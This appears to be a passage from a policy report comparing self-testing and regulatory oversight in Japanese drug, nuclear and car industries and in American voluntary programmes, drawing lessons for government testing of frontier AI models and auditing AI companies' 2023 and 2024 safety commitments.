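Under the ruling, guidance is one of the tools an official may choose, provided it is likely to be effective. An official who wrote to a company expecting to be ignored would probably not have met this standard. However, the court relied on the minister's power to compel the companies and on the state's earlier approval of the product. Its reasoning would be difficult to apply to an agency that tests AI models by agreement and has no power to stop their release.

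### False records at the generic-drug makers

By 2020, Japanese drug makers had long been under binding manufacturing rules and regular inspections. That December it emerged that Kobayashi Kako, a maker of generic drugs in Fukui Prefecture, had mixed a sleeping drug into a batch of antifungal tablets. Pharmacies had supplied the batch to 344 patients. More than 200 suffered serious effects such as dizziness or loss of consciousness, and some died. According to JGA News' *小林化工に歴代最長116日間の業務停止命令* (2021), from the generic-drug industry's own association, investigators found that workers had been topping up ingredients during production, which the approved procedure did not allow, and had picked up the wrong one.

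The company kept two sets of records for about 390 of its roughly 500 products, including a false set to show the prefecture's inspectors. It made about 180 products by unapproved methods and skipped some of the tests required before shipment. The president had known about false records and unapproved methods since some time between 2005 and 2007. The company corrected the paperwork for some products but kept selling many others unchanged.

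Inspectors had been reading invented records for about 13 years or more, and the truth came out only because patients collapsed. This was a failure of binding rules rather than guidance, since the legal duty to test did not produce real tests while the company could expect its false records to pass inspection.

In February 2021, Fukui Prefecture ordered the company to suspend business for 116 days, the longest such suspension on record. The previous record was 110 days, imposed in 2016 on Kaketsuken, one of the five manufacturers in the HIV settlement.

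The case led to the discovery of violations at several other manufacturers, including Nichi-Iko, a much larger company. According to *Influence of generic drug supply restrictions on quetiapine tablet dispensing ratio*, some had tampered with quality tests. They are unlikely to have all begun cheating in 2020, so inspectors had probably missed violations elsewhere too.

Strict enforcement also disrupted the supply of medicines. The government had promoted generics to save money, and their share of the market where they competed with branded drugs rose from 46.9% in 2013 to 79.0% in 2022. *Impact of drug shortages on the work of hospital pharmacists in Japan* (2025) describes how hospitals ran short of medicines when the authorities suspended manufacturers.

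## Inquiries into nuclear and car safety tests run by Japanese companies

Japan's nuclear operators and carmakers, like its drug makers, test the safety of their own products and report the results to a ministry. AI developers that evaluate their own models are in much the same position. The law required carmakers to test, but the ministry only asked nuclear operators to prepare for the worst accidents. Both arrangements failed, and the inquiries that followed obtained internal records that outsiders rarely see.

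### The request of 1992

Engineers design a nuclear plant to withstand a fixed list of accidents. A severe accident goes beyond that list and can melt the reactor's fuel, as happened at Three Mile Island in 1979 and Chernobyl in 1986. In 1992 Japan's Nuclear Safety Commission, which advised the government, judged that existing rules made such an accident extremely unlikely in Japan, but it encouraged operators to prepare for one anyway. That July MITI, the ministry that then regulated the plants, asked the operators to make these preparations.

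Tokyo Electric Power Company (TEPCO), the owner of the Fukushima Daiichi plant, developed its measures between 1994 and 2002. According to its *Fukushima Nuclear Accident Analysis Report* (2012), the company gave its reactors several new ways to receive cooling water, some through pipes built for other purposes, such as fighting fires. It also wrote procedures and trained its staff.

Operators looked for weak points using probabilistic safety assessment, which estimates how likely each chain of failures is to end in melted fuel. If a pump fails once in 1,000 attempts to start it, its backup fails once in 100, and the failures are independent, both will fail together once in 100,000 attempts. This figure does not apply when a flood disables both pumps, because the failures then share a cause.

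The assessments covered failures that begin inside a running plant, such as a burst pipe. They left out earthquakes, tsunamis and reactors shut down for maintenance because, according to TEPCO, nobody had yet established the method for those cases. The company kept studying earthquakes after it finished the programme. On 11 March 2011 a tsunami flooded Fukushima Daiichi and cut off its power. The plant lost almost all the equipment staff would have used in an accident, including the additions, and three reactors melted down.

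The request had led to real engineering work over most of a decade. But the operators decided which dangers to prepare for, and no rule required them to reconsider the ones they had set aside.

### Falsified records at TEPCO

By 2002 the Nuclear and Industrial Safety Agency (NISA) had taken over the regulation of nuclear plants. That August it said it suspected TEPCO of falsifying inspection and repair records in 29 cases at three plants. Most of the cases dated from the late 1980s and the 1990s, and some concealed cracks in the shroud, the steel cylinder around a reactor's core. An engineer who had worked for a contractor had tipped off the government two years earlier. While NISA looked into the claim, it gave TEPCO information that identified the engineer.

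Many of the records came from inspections that TEPCO carried out voluntarily. The law had no rule on how large a crack a working reactor could safely have, so a company that reported a crack risked a long shutdown. But TEPCO also cheated on a compulsory leak test. In 1991 and 1992, staff pumped air into the containment vessel of Fukushima Daiichi's first reactor to hide how much it leaked. The government ordered TEPCO to shut that reactor down for a year.

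Parliament then required operators by law to carry out their own inspections. *Layers of the Law* (Pardieck, 2013) describes how the government also set up a technical body in 2003, with about 400 staff, to give NISA its own expertise. TEPCO introduced a quality management system and tried to encourage whistle-blowing, though another scandal followed in 2006. These reforms dealt with false records, but preparing for severe accidents remained voluntary.

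### What the parliamentary commission found

After the Fukushima accident, Japan's parliament chartered an independent commission for the first time in its history. The commission called the accident "manmade" and blamed it on collusion between the government, the regulators and TEPCO (NAIIC, 2012).

Its evidence shows how the voluntary approach worked in practice. Regulators asked operators what they wanted before introducing a new rule. In one case, the Nuclear Safety Commission told operators that they need not consider a long loss of all power, then asked them to write the justification for leaving it out. TEPCO opposed new rules through the industry's federation because they could interrupt plant operations and weaken its position in lawsuits by implying that its reactors were not safe enough, contrary to what it had told the court.

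The regulator, the Nuclear and Industrial Safety Agency (NISA), had its own reason to go along with the industry. It belonged to the Ministry of Economy, Trade and Industry, MITI's successor, which also promoted nuclear power. NISA knew about emergency measures that American regulators had required after the attacks of 11 September 2001, but did not pass them on to the Tokyo Electric Power Company (TEPCO). NAIIC, the Japanese parliament's commission on the Fukushima accident, thought these measures might have prevented it.

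The clearest example of a weak request is NISA's instruction to operators in September 2006 to check their existing plants against a new seismic guideline. TEPCO submitted interim reports on the reactor buildings in 2008 and 2009 and left tsunamis for the final report. By December 2010 it privately expected to finish that report sometime between the 2011 and 2015 financial years, but it had announced no date. It said geological surveys took time and every operator was competing for the same few engineers. According to NAIIC, TEPCO and NISA knew that the reactors needed reinforcing, but NISA left it to the company to act. When the earthquake struck, four and a half years after the instruction, TEPCO had done none of the required reinforcement on the three reactors that later melted down.

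### Capture or a mistake

TEPCO gave a different explanation in 2012, saying that the tsunami had exceeded what anyone knew. The government's earthquake researchers admitted afterwards that they had not expected so many sections of the fault to rupture together. TEPCO had calculated in 2008 that a tsunami might reach 15.7 metres at the southern end of the site, where the main buildings stood about 10 metres above sea level. But this figure assumed that a historical earthquake from further north had instead occurred off Fukushima, where no large one was on record. TEPCO considered the result unrealistic and asked the Japan Society of Civil Engineers to develop a proper model. Another calculation, based on the tsunami of 869, gave a maximum height of 8.9 metres.

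This reply is serious, and the mistake about the tsunami was probably genuine. However, TEPCO could have acted on the 15.7-metre figure without believing it. A study group set up by NISA and its technical body had already found in 2006 that much of the electrical equipment would fail if water stood one metre above ground level. TEPCO objects that the group never considered how likely such a flood was. But TEPCO could have installed watertight doors and a few generators on higher ground before the experts agreed on a probability, and these would have been inexpensive for a company of its size. The immaturity of tsunami science also does not explain why TEPCO had not reinforced the reactors against earthquakes.

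TEPCO later abandoned much of this defence. Its *Fukushima Nuclear Accident Summary & Nuclear Safety Reform Plan* (2013) acknowledged that the company had thought severe accidents too unlikely to justify much more work, and had worried that new measures would alarm residents and make its existing plants look unsafe.

The law professor J. Mark Ramseyer, whom Pardieck cites, argues that a nuclear operator's shareholders have too little reason to pay for preventing the worst accidents. Japanese law makes the operator liable without limit, but a company cannot pay out more than it owns, so its shareholders lose nothing from damage beyond that point. This explanation does not depend on regulatory capture or a mistake. It would apply to any company whose product could cause more damage than the company is worth, even if the law required the company to pay compensation.

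Four separate bodies investigated the Fukushima accident. According to *Lessons From Fukushima*, an assessment of their work, each investigation was started by people who expected the others to be biased. TEPCO's first account served the company's interests, and a commission that aimed to strengthen parliament's oversight had some reason to find that the ministries had failed. An American committee had less at stake. Its report, the National Research Council's *Lessons Learned from the Fukushima Nuclear Accident* (2014), ends with a chapter on Japan's nuclear safety culture, although the committee's instructions had not explicitly mentioned the subject.

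The two main explanations are fairly compatible. TEPCO's engineers misjudged the tsunami risk, and because the regulator deferred to the company, nobody with any power made them defend their judgment.

### Binding rules for existing reactors

In June 2012 parliament created an independent regulator, the Nuclear Regulation Authority (NRA), which replaced NISA that September. Parliament also made severe-accident measures compulsory and allowed the NRA to apply new requirements to reactors already licensed.

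In its 2013 outline of the requirements, the NRA asked for mobile equipment and a separate specialised safety facility. Operators must also show that their measures would prevent serious damage to the core, failure of the containment vessel, and damage to spent fuel in storage pools. They must do the same for a reactor that is shut down, one of the cases the voluntary assessments had left out. The regulator has enforced its deadlines. Kyushu Electric Power had to stop a reactor at its Sendai plant in March 2020 because it had not finished the specialised facility in time.

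Binding rules created a different problem, which a ten-year review by the Investigation Commission on the Fukushima Nuclear Accident (2026) describes as "homework style" regulation. The regulator sets tasks, the operator completes them, and a pass supposedly guarantees that the plant is safe. The review contrasts this with setting an objective, such as protecting residents in an accident, and letting the operator work out how to meet it. The second approach makes a company think about dangers that the regulator has not listed. But it resembles what MITI did in 1992, and it would need a regulator able to reject a poor plan.

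Informal pressure also persists. Pardieck found that volumes of regulation govern when a reactor may operate, but the final decision depends on a "gentlemen's agreement" with local governments. Operators take these unwritten agreements seriously because it would be very hard to run a plant against the will of its neighbours.

### How Daihatsu passed its crash tests

A Japanese carmaker cannot mass-produce a model for the road until the state has approved the type. The National Traffic Safety and Environment Laboratory judges whether the model meets the standards, and the maker promises to build every car the same way. Without this system, officials would have to check every car individually, according to the transport ministry's panel on type-approval misconduct (2024). An examiner watches some of the tests, and the maker runs others alone and submits the results.

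In April 2023 Daihatsu, a small-car maker that Toyota owns, admitted that its staff had cut notches into the door linings of test cars so that the plastic would break without sharp edges in a side collision. The cars it sold did not have these notches. The company appointed an outside committee of a former transport ministry official and two lawyers, one of them a former senior judge. The committee interviewed 147 people and received questionnaire responses from 3,642.

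Daihatsu's third-party committee (2023) found 174 further irregularities. In 143 cases staff had put false information in test reports, in 28 they had tampered with cars or equipment, and in three they had manipulated the original data. The oldest case dated from 1989, and cases became more common from 2014. Toyota's *Notice of Additional Procedural Irregularities by Daihatsu in Certification Applications* (2023) reported that the irregularities affected 64 models and three engines. The affected models included cars delivered to Toyota, Mazda and Subaru, according to Fortune (2023).

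Some of the cheating looks trivial. Engineers who had crashed a car slightly too fast in a pedestrian test recorded a lower speed. The car had passed a harder test than the rules required, but they did not want to explain the difference. Other cases were worse. On several models, staff set off the side airbags with a timer because the computer that should have detected the collision was not ready. In November 1998, an examiner watched a head-on crash test of a small truck. After the crash, staff replaced part of the real result with data they had prepared beforehand from a rehearsal, then gave it to the examiner.

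The committee blamed Daihatsu's executives more than the staff, whom it described as ordinary employees in a desperate position. Daihatsu prided itself on developing cars quickly. Its schedules left no time for problems, and certification came last, so every earlier delay reduced the time for it. Colleagues took passing for granted. Crash tests destroy cars, and the testers had few to spare. From 2013 the same department ran many of the crash tests, wrote up the results and prepared the documents for the authorities, which left nobody else to notice a false figure.

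Staff had at least partly warned their superiors. In 2019 and 2020 they reported errors in certification documents and told a meeting that included top management that a proper solution would need a longer schedule. The company extended the schedule by two weeks. Its internal hotline received 1,968 messages between 2011 and mid-2023, but none of them mentioned the fraud, which came to light because somebody reported it to an outside organisation.

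The committee found almost no evidence that managers at Daihatsu had ordered or tolerated the cheating. This finding is a problem for the cost model of voluntary testing, which treats a company as a single decision-maker weighing the penalty for getting caught. The engineers were worried about what would happen to them if the car failed and the launch slipped. A heavier fine on the company would have changed their behaviour only if it had led executives to give them more time. AI evaluators who get a nearly finished model shortly before its launch could face similar pressure.

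### Whether the cars were unsafe

The transport ministry's count is smaller than the committee's because it covers only Japanese approvals. The ministry announced on 20 December 2023 that there were 142 such cases, and that Daihatsu had concluded that in 141 of them the cars met the standards or their stated specifications were sound. Manila Bulletin's *Toyota subsidiary to halt shipment of all models over rigged safety tests* (2023) reported that neither Toyota nor Daihatsu knew of any accident caused by the falsification.

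Most of the cars would therefore probably have passed an honest test, but this conclusion again relies on the company's own assurances. In January 2024 the ministry revoked the approvals of three models because of especially serious misconduct. According to the panel, the state laboratory then tested them and found that they failed the standard for fuel leaks in a rear collision.

The ministry also issued a correction order to Daihatsu (2024), which demanded a plan within a month and a progress report every quarter.

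### Other makers, and what inspections missed

The panel lists three earlier scandals, each of which had led the ministry to tighten its checks.

| Exposed | Makers | Misconduct | What the ministry changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | Mitsubishi Motors, Suzuki | Measured a car's resistance to motion, which affects fuel-economy results, by an unlawful method; Mitsubishi also manipulated the figure | The laboratory began to check makers' figures, and false applications clearly carried penalties |
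| 2017–18 | Nissan, Subaru, Suzuki | Irregularities in final inspections, including checks by unqualified staff | Inspectors stopped announcing their visits, and in 2019 the ministry gained the power to issue correction orders |
| 2022 | Hino | Falsified fuel or emissions tests, affecting all 14 of its current engines | Makers had to submit data from long-distance emissions tests |

Before the second of these reforms, some factories had sent unqualified staff away from the inspection line on the day of the audit. The fraud at Daihatsu was going on throughout, and none of the reforms uncovered it.

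In 2023 Toyota Industries, a maker of industrial engines, also admitted rewriting engine software and swapping parts in the middle of endurance tests. The ministry then told 85 companies to investigate themselves. By the end of May 2024 Honda had reported misconduct affecting 22 models, Toyota seven, Mazda five, Yamaha three and Suzuki one. In early July Toyota said it had found nothing more, but ministry inspectors visited and found violations on another seven models. The ministry issued a correction order to Toyota but gave Honda, Mazda and Yamaha only guidance to carry out the reforms they had proposed.

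The panel wanted the ministry to take finished cars off production lines and test them, as authorities in Europe and the United States already do. It also wanted each maker to name a director responsible for certification. It postponed a decision on fines linked to sales, arguing that lost production and reputation had already hurt the companies badly.

Some of the panel's other proposals depend on the companies' honesty. Makers would assess their own internal controls, and those with good assessments could expect fewer inspections, which would save the ministry work. But a department that falsifies crash data could also falsify its assessment. The panel saw this problem and recommended outside assessors, though it expected that finding enough qualified ones would take time. It also proposed regular meetings between senior officials and executives, which might produce more realistic schedules,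 but nuclear regulators had also consulted their industry closely.

### Weak duty and weak verification

The six conditions for real safety testing show where each system went wrong.

| Condition | Severe nuclear accidents, 1992–2011 | Car certification |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Access and time | Operators had years and full access to their plants, but no settled method for tsunamis | Daihatsu's testers had too few cars and no time to repeat a test |
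| 2. Independence | Operators assessed themselves, under a ministry that promoted nuclear power | Makers ran the tests, and a state laboratory watched only some of them |
| 3. The model can fail | No binding pass mark | Yes, with detailed international standards |
| 4. Failing changes what happens | The operator decided | A failed model could not go on sale, so staff hid failures |
| 5. Outside checking | Regulators rarely challenged what operators had left out | Audits missed fraud for decades |
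| 6. Coverage | The request went to every operator, but they left out the same dangers | Every maker of mass-produced cars |

The nuclear programme's main problem was that it placed only a weak duty on TEPCO. The company seems to have installed most of the equipment it said it had, so more inspections of that equipment would have found little wrong. Somebody needed the power to require more equipment, but a regulator that shared TEPCO's view of tsunamis might not have used that power.

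The carmakers had a strict duty, and their tests had clear pass marks and real consequences. Those consequences gave staff a reason to cheat, and nobody was checking closely enough to stop them. Checking was also too weak at TEPCO, which falsified records of both voluntary and compulsory tests, and at the generic-drug makers, which kept double sets of records.

Weak verification is easier to fix in the car industry than it would be in AI. Transport officials can take a car from the production line and repeat a crash test without the maker's consent. A government laboratory that tests AI models by agreement can repeat a developer's test only if the developer provides the model, and it must trust that the public will use the same version.

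## Studies of voluntary programmes and agency guidance in other fields

Japanese firms mostly followed an agency's requests while it controlled something they needed, and they could comply on paper only when nobody checked. Research on American chemical plants, drug makers, banks and nuclear operators has found much the same pattern, which makes the Japanese experience a better guide to how AI developers in California will behave.

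### A chemical industry code without penalties

In 1984 an accident at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people and damaged the reputation of the whole chemical industry. Between 1980 and 1990 the share of the public with a favourable opinion of the industry fell from 30% to 14%. In October 1989 the industry's main American trade association responded with Responsible Care, a programme that every member had to adopt.

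The programme's six codes contain more than 100 management practices, but they set no limits on pollution. One requires "ongoing reduction of wastes and releases" without giving an amount. As King and Lenox point out in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (2000), a company could satisfy this by using less paper in its offices. Each company graded its own progress, and its chief executive signed the result. One of the association's board members described the approach as a "velvet glove, but no iron fist", and the association had not expelled a company for failing to meet the codes.

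King and Lenox tested the programme using the toxic releases that plants must report to the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA). Their data covered 3,606 plants from 1987 to 1996. The plants belonged to about 1,500 companies, of which 130 were members in 1990 and 160 in 1996. King and Lenox weighted each chemical by its toxicity, so that a pound of arsenic counted as much as 5,000 pounds of rubbing alcohol. They compared each plant's releases with what they would expect from a plant of its size in the same line of business.

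The companies that joined were dirtier than similar companies that stayed out. In the main comparison, members also improved more slowly than non-members. A second test controlled for lasting differences between companies, but it relied on the few that joined or left after 1990. It also found slower improvement among members, though the result was not statistically significant. King and Lenox are therefore more confident that the programme failed to speed up its members' improvement than that the programme slowed it down.

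A heavily polluting company has good reason to join a voluntary programme. After an accident, it can cite its membership as evidence that it was careful, and outsiders find it harder to tell good companies from bad ones when all have signed the same code. *The prospects for industry self-regulation of environmental externalities* (Lenox, 2004) lists this among the standard problems of self-regulation, along with members who shirk and companies that benefit from the efforts of others. *Policing Pollution* (Gunningham, 1994), a study for an Australian research council, found collective action problems in Responsible Care. A developer that signs a testing agreement gets similar protection even if the tests are poor.

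Toxic releases from the industry as a whole fell by nearly half over the decade. They fell faster after 1990 because companies outside the programme sped up their reductions. King and Lenox suggest that Responsible Care may have drawn public attention to those companies, which would mean that it influenced non-members instead of its own members. Lenox later attributed the industry's progress mainly to public pressure and more efficient production, according to the Duke Chronicle's *Fuqua study finds pollution problems* (2002).

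The study's main weakness is that it explains very little of the variation in how fast companies improved. Plants tend to cut pollution in unpredictable jumps, when they install new equipment. Members may also have reported their releases more carefully than others, which would have made them look dirtier at the start. The data cover only routine and accidental releases of toxic chemicals, so they cannot show whether the codes on emergency planning or worker safety did any good.

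By 2002 the industry had replaced the codes with a new management system and added a compulsory security programme that outsiders verified. King wrote in *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation?* (Tuck School of Business) that effective programmes discipline their members through campaign groups or the threat of regulation, and that the more successful ones often have third parties check compliance.

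### Promises made under a regulator's eye

Responsible Care had no inspectors, but Short and Toffel (2010), in *Making Self-Regulation More Than Merely Symbolic*, studied companies that did face them. They examined which American industrial plants covered by the Clean Air Act followed through on commitments to police themselves. Plants did so more often when regulators watched them and their competitors closely, and when they had made the commitment without an explicit threat of sanctions. Plants with poor compliance records were significantly less likely to follow through. Short and Toffel concluded that self-regulation can be useful but cannot replace enforcement.

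The study was observational. Regulators choose which plants to watch, and plants that volunteer without a threat may have been more conscientious to begin with. Still, the finding about poor compliers fits what happened in the chemical industry, where the dirtier companies joined and did not catch up with the cleaner ones.

Regulators often reward cooperation by inspecting less. Under a policy the EPA adopted in 1995, companies that audit themselves and report their own violations can expect lower penalties. Another study by Toffel and Short found that companies that reported their violations later got fewer inspections too. Companies with internal audit systems did perform better than comparable companies, so regulators' trust was justified on average. But if close surveillance helps make companies keep their promises, an agency that relaxes it as a reward risks companies breaking later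 ones.

The OECD's *Voluntary Approaches for Environmental Policy* (2003) is the broadest assessment. It drew on new case studies and covered voluntary schemes used alone and in combination with other policies. It concluded that their effect on the environment was "often questionable" and their economic efficiency "generally low". These findings depend on which cases were included and on estimates of what companies would have done anyway, but they show that disappointment with voluntary schemes extended beyond the chemical industry.

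### Pollution agreements in Kitakyushu

A more encouraging example is the pollution control agreements that many Japanese local governments made with individual companies. These were more formal than ordinary guidance because both sides signed them, but few reached a court and their legal force stayed unclear. *Pollution control agreements in Japan* (Matsuno, 2007) reports that earlier case studies found the agreements did more than any other policy to reduce sulphur oxides, harmful gases from burning coal and oil.

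Kitakyushu, an industrial city in southern Japan, is the usual example. The Institute for Global Environmental Strategies studied how the city managed pollution from 1970 to 2000. The agreements were voluntary, but the study stressed that public pressure pushed companies towards them and that the city government built up its ability to enforce them. It also stressed that companies found ways to pollute less while they continued to grow.

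It is uncertain how much the agreements contributed to Japan's rapid progress on pollution in the early 1970s, because Japan also tightened its national pollution laws and offered companies cheap loans for cleaner equipment in the same years. Elliott and Okubo examine the loans and the agreements side by side, since either could have contributed. Companies need less pressure to comply when they get help with the cost. A government could similarly help AI developers by supplying experts and computing power for the tests.

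Matsuno's own evidence comes from two questionnaire surveys. They showed that large and small local governments used the agreements differently, so what worked in Kitakyushu may not have worked in a small town with no pollution experts.

### Why American companies treat guidance as binding

American agencies publish huge amounts of guidance on how they intend to interpret the law or use their discretion. Most of it is addressed to whole industries, unlike Japanese administrative guidance, which is directed at particular companies. Neither kind is supposed to be binding. *Federal Agency Guidance and the Power to Bind* (Parrillo, 2019) examines why companies so often treat American guidance as if it were.

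Parrillo, a law professor at Yale, interviewed 135 people in 2016 and 2017, most of them for an hour or more. About a quarter were serving officials, almost half worked in industry, and most of the rest came from campaign groups and unions. Their expertise covered eight areas of regulation, especially medicines and the environment. Parrillo found that companies were often under overwhelming pressure to follow guidance, and that the pressure depended mainly on how the law structured their relationship with the agency.

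The most obvious source of pressure is a requirement to get approval in advance. A drug maker cannot sell a new medicine until the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) approves it, and it does not want to spend $100 million on a trial that the agency then rejects. GlaxoSmithKline's general counsel said that when the FDA says "jump", a company asks "how high?" Delay can matter as much as refusal. Carmakers do what the EPA wants because they cannot ship a new model without its emissions certificate, and a year's delay would let a competitor get ahead. Paper mills also need EPA permits, but a mill that applies on time can keep using its old permit until the new one arrives, so it is freer to argue with the agency.

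This kind of leverage may disappear once the company has what it wants. An EPA official said that a pesticide maker will do almost anything the agency asks before registration but can refuse its requests afterwards.

Banks follow guidance largely because they meet their regulators so often. The rules are so complicated that examiners will always find something wrong, and a bank wants them to treat it as an honest mistake. One examiner criticised a bank by citing an article that the examiner had written for a Federal Reserve magazine. The bank's advisers thought this was improper, but the bank didn't want a fight. One interviewee thought a bank would give up a business worth $10 million or $20 million to avoid antagonising its regulator, but might resist over one worth $100 million.

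Companies also employ people to maintain good relations with the agency. Drug makers have regulatory affairs departments, and since the 1990s many large companies have hired compliance officers, sometimes by the hundred. Several interviewees said that these employees were reluctant to challenge an agency and tended to treat guidance as law, even when the company's lawyers knew that it was not. The chief regulatory officer of one medical device maker had brought lawyers to only a handful of FDA meetings in 25 years. The pressures on these employees favour compliance, whereas similar pressures on engineers at Daihatsu led them to cheat.

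Finally, some agencies can ruin an organisation that disputes their guidance. The health department can exclude a hospital from Medicare, the public insurance programme for older Americans, and at least three hospitals closed soon after they were excluded. Few companies will risk that to argue about whether guidance is binding.

Some interviewees thought that companies exaggerated the danger of offending the FDA. They said its reviewers judged each drug on the data and often did not know about the company's other disputes with the agency. If so, companies obeyed partly because they feared a punishment the FDA rarely imposed. This is relevant to the argument over Japan's trade ministry, because it shows that an agency that rarely punishes is not necessarily weak. But the FDA can refuse to approve a drug, and companies have seen it do so.

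Parrillo found his interviewees by asking well-connected people for names, then asking the people they named for more. This method suits a poorly understood subject but does not produce a representative sample. More than half of the interviewees outside government had once worked for an agency. The interviews are also much stronger evidence of what companies feel they must do than of how thoroughly they do it.

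### Which pressures AI developers face

Workplace safety is the clearest exception in Parrillo's study. A former official of the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) said that the average builder or manufacturer followed its guidance "not at all". The table compares OSHA with the fields where guidance had more influence, and adds an assessment of American frontier developers whom the government asks for a voluntary test.

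| Pressure | Where it is strong | Workplace safety | Frontier developers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approval in advance | New medicines, pesticides and car models | None | None before releasing a model |
| Repeated contact | Banks have a long examination about once a year, and the largest have examiners on site all year | Roughly one inspection per employer every 70 to 140 years | Potentially frequent, because they release new models often |
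| In-house staff | Regulatory affairs and compliance departments | Full-time safety staff are rare in companies with fewer than 500 to 1,000 employees | Safety and policy teams, though they may not defer to an agency |
| Cost of enforcement | Exclusion from Medicare can close a hospital | Fines are often $3,000 to $5,000 | Low if no law stands behind the request |

AI developers are in a different position from a small builder, but they lack the two strongest reasons to obey. Government contracts could partly replace the power of approval, at least for a company that earns a lot from them. Repeated contact may help less than it does in banking. Bank examiners' findings can lead to a lower rating, a blocked merger or a fine, whereas an AI tester who finds a dangerous ability may have no rule to apply.

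In-house safety staff could make a developer more or less willing to follow guidance on testing. Large companies with good safety departments paid more attention to OSHA's guidance than small ones did, but a lawyer who represented employers said that the most sophisticated of them "know more than OSHA" and found its guidance frustrating. Developers likewise usually know more about their own models than a government does. Their safety teams may welcome an outside test that helps them argue against colleagues who want to launch quickly, or they may see it as a waste of time.

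Parrillo also raises a problem with guidance that is too lenient. Companies gladly follow it, and the people the law was meant to protect seldom take part in the individual cases where officials apply it. American courts will hear some challenges to such guidance, unlike the Japanese courts that turned away the shopkeepers in Iwate. But a campaign group can hardly object to a weak safety test if it does not know what the testers agreed to.

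### Nuclear operators who inspect each other

After the Three Mile Island accident in 1979, American nuclear operators set up the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO). It inspects its members' plants with teams that include experienced staff from other operators. King and Lenox report that Joseph Rees, who studied the institute in detail, concluded in 1994 that it had greatly reduced the risk of accidents.

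INPO relies on outside pressure as well as good will. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission, the government regulator, can close a plant, and the insurers who would have to pay for an accident add further pressure. INPO twice gave its assessment of a plant to the regulator, which then carried out its own inspection and, in one case, ordered the plant to shut down. Rees called the regulator a "gorilla in the closet". INPO's inspectors came from the industry and knew what to look for, and a plant that ignored them risked an inspection by the regulator.

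Rees also noted that the nuclear power industry had only a few companies and that regulation limited competition among them. Frontier AI developers are also few, but they compete fiercely. In the 1980s, an electricity company that shut a reactor for repairs did not usually lose customers to another company, and it could let another company's engineers inspect its plant without revealing much of commercial value. An AI developer that opened an unreleased model to its rivals would show them what it planned to sell.

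The evidence for INPO's success is a detailed study of a single institution, with no similar industry for comparison. The regulator also tightened its own rules after Three Mile Island, and serious accidents are too rare to measure INPO's effect. Japan offers a rough comparison. Its operators before Fukushima were also a small group with little competition, but their regulator seldom challenged their omissions. This suggests that self-regulation, even in a small, close industry, needs a regulator that is prepared to act.

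### Where the studies agree and where they clash

The studies agree fairly well that for a voluntary scheme to work, someone outside the company has to know what it is really doing, and the company has to face consequences for a bad result. Both conditions held for INPO's members and apparently for companies in Kitakyushu, but neither held for Responsible Care's members in its first years. The studies also suggest that the number of signatories is a poor measure of success, because the companies that most need to improve may be keen to join and then do little.

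In the model by Segerson and Miceli, a more credible threat of legislation produces a stricter voluntary agreement. Short and Toffel found that companies kept their commitments better when nobody had explicitly threatened them. These results are compatible because the model concerns what a company will agree to, while Short and Toffel measured what companies did afterwards. A threat brings in companies that would rather have stayed out, and these are the most likely to do less than they agreed to. A government that pressures a reluctant developer into a testing agreement should therefore expect to inspect that developer more closely than one that volunteered.

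Close relationships between agencies and companies can also help or harm oversight. Parrillo's interviewees said trust was one reason companies followed guidance and reported their own mistakes. In Japan, close ties between the finance ministry and the banks went along with lenient inspections and risky loans. American bank regulators have not fully resolved this tension. They sometimes move examiners to other banks to keep them from becoming too friendly with the people they examine, but they also like to keep the same team in place because it knows the bank and whom to ask. AI testers face the same choice, and they lose more by rotating staff, since few people outside the companies understand the models well.

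## Audits of AI companies against their own promises

Frontier developers have signed several sets of voluntary safety promises, most recently the September accord of 2026. Outsiders have had time to check how well the companies kept the promises they made to the White House in 2023 and at a summit in Seoul in 2024.

### What the companies promised about testing

Seven companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta, agreed to eight commitments in July 2023. Eight more companies signed that September, and Apple signed in July 2024. The first-round text, the White House's *Ensuring Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy AI*, commits the companies to "internal and external red-teaming of models or systems", with attention to weapons, hacking and models that can copy themselves. The companies also promise to publish a report on every significant new model. Each report should include "the safety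 evaluations conducted", except for details of dangerous abilities that would be irresponsible to publish.

The text does not specify how much red-teaming is enough, what result would count as a failure or when the report is due. It also covers only models more powerful than any on the market at the time, while the September version covers models more powerful than the signing company's own best.

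The British and South Korean governments obtained a second set of promises from 16 companies in May 2024. AGORA's archived copy of *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024) shows that each company promised to assess a model's risks, "including before deploying that model or system". Each also promised to set thresholds beyond which a severe risk would be intolerable, and to publish them in a safety framework before the next summit, in France in early 2025. Each agreed "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all" if it could not keep the risk below its threshold.

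On paper, the Seoul promise therefore meets one of the conditions for real testing, which is that failing a test changes what the developer does. But the company sets the threshold and judges whether its model has crossed it, and it has to consider outside testers' results only "as appropriate".

### Scores for the 2023 promises

Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, split the eight commitments into 30 indicators, each taken word for word from the text. They searched what the 16 companies had published by the end of 2024, and gave a company a point for an indicator only if its own documents showed it had done what the indicator describes. Two researchers separately scored all 480 pairs of company and indicator and agreed on about three-quarters of them. They disagreed about the rest largely because the commitments are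 vague, and settled those scores by discussion.

The companies averaged 53%. OpenAI scored highest, at 83%, and Apple lowest, at 13%, though Apple had signed only five months before the cut-off. The companies did best on the commitment to label AI-generated sound and images, averaging 92%, but half of them made no such products and got most of the points automatically. The eight that did make them averaged 84%. The lowest average was for protecting model weights from theft, which the paper gives as 17% in one place and 23% in another because it scores the software company Palantir inconsistently.

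The average score for red-teaming was only 35%, but this figure combines two very different groups of companies. Six (Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI) belonged to the Frontier Model Forum, an industry association, and the others did not. The table shows how many companies in each group had documented each step.

| Documented step | Six Forum members | Ten other companies |
|---|---|---|
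| Described what its model can do | 6 | 10 |
| Red-teamed the model itself | 6 | 1 |
| Had outsiders red-team it | 4 | 4 |
| Covered every risk the commitment lists | 2 | 0 |
| Published safety evaluations | 5 | 0 |
| Shared non-public information with the government | 2 | 0 |

The six Forum members averaged 74%. The overall average understates how well the frontier developers did, because several of the other ten companies hardly develop models of their own. All 16 companies described what their models can do, which also helps sell the models. Only Anthropic and OpenAI documented red-teaming for every listed risk, and only those two had agreements giving a government body direct access to their models.

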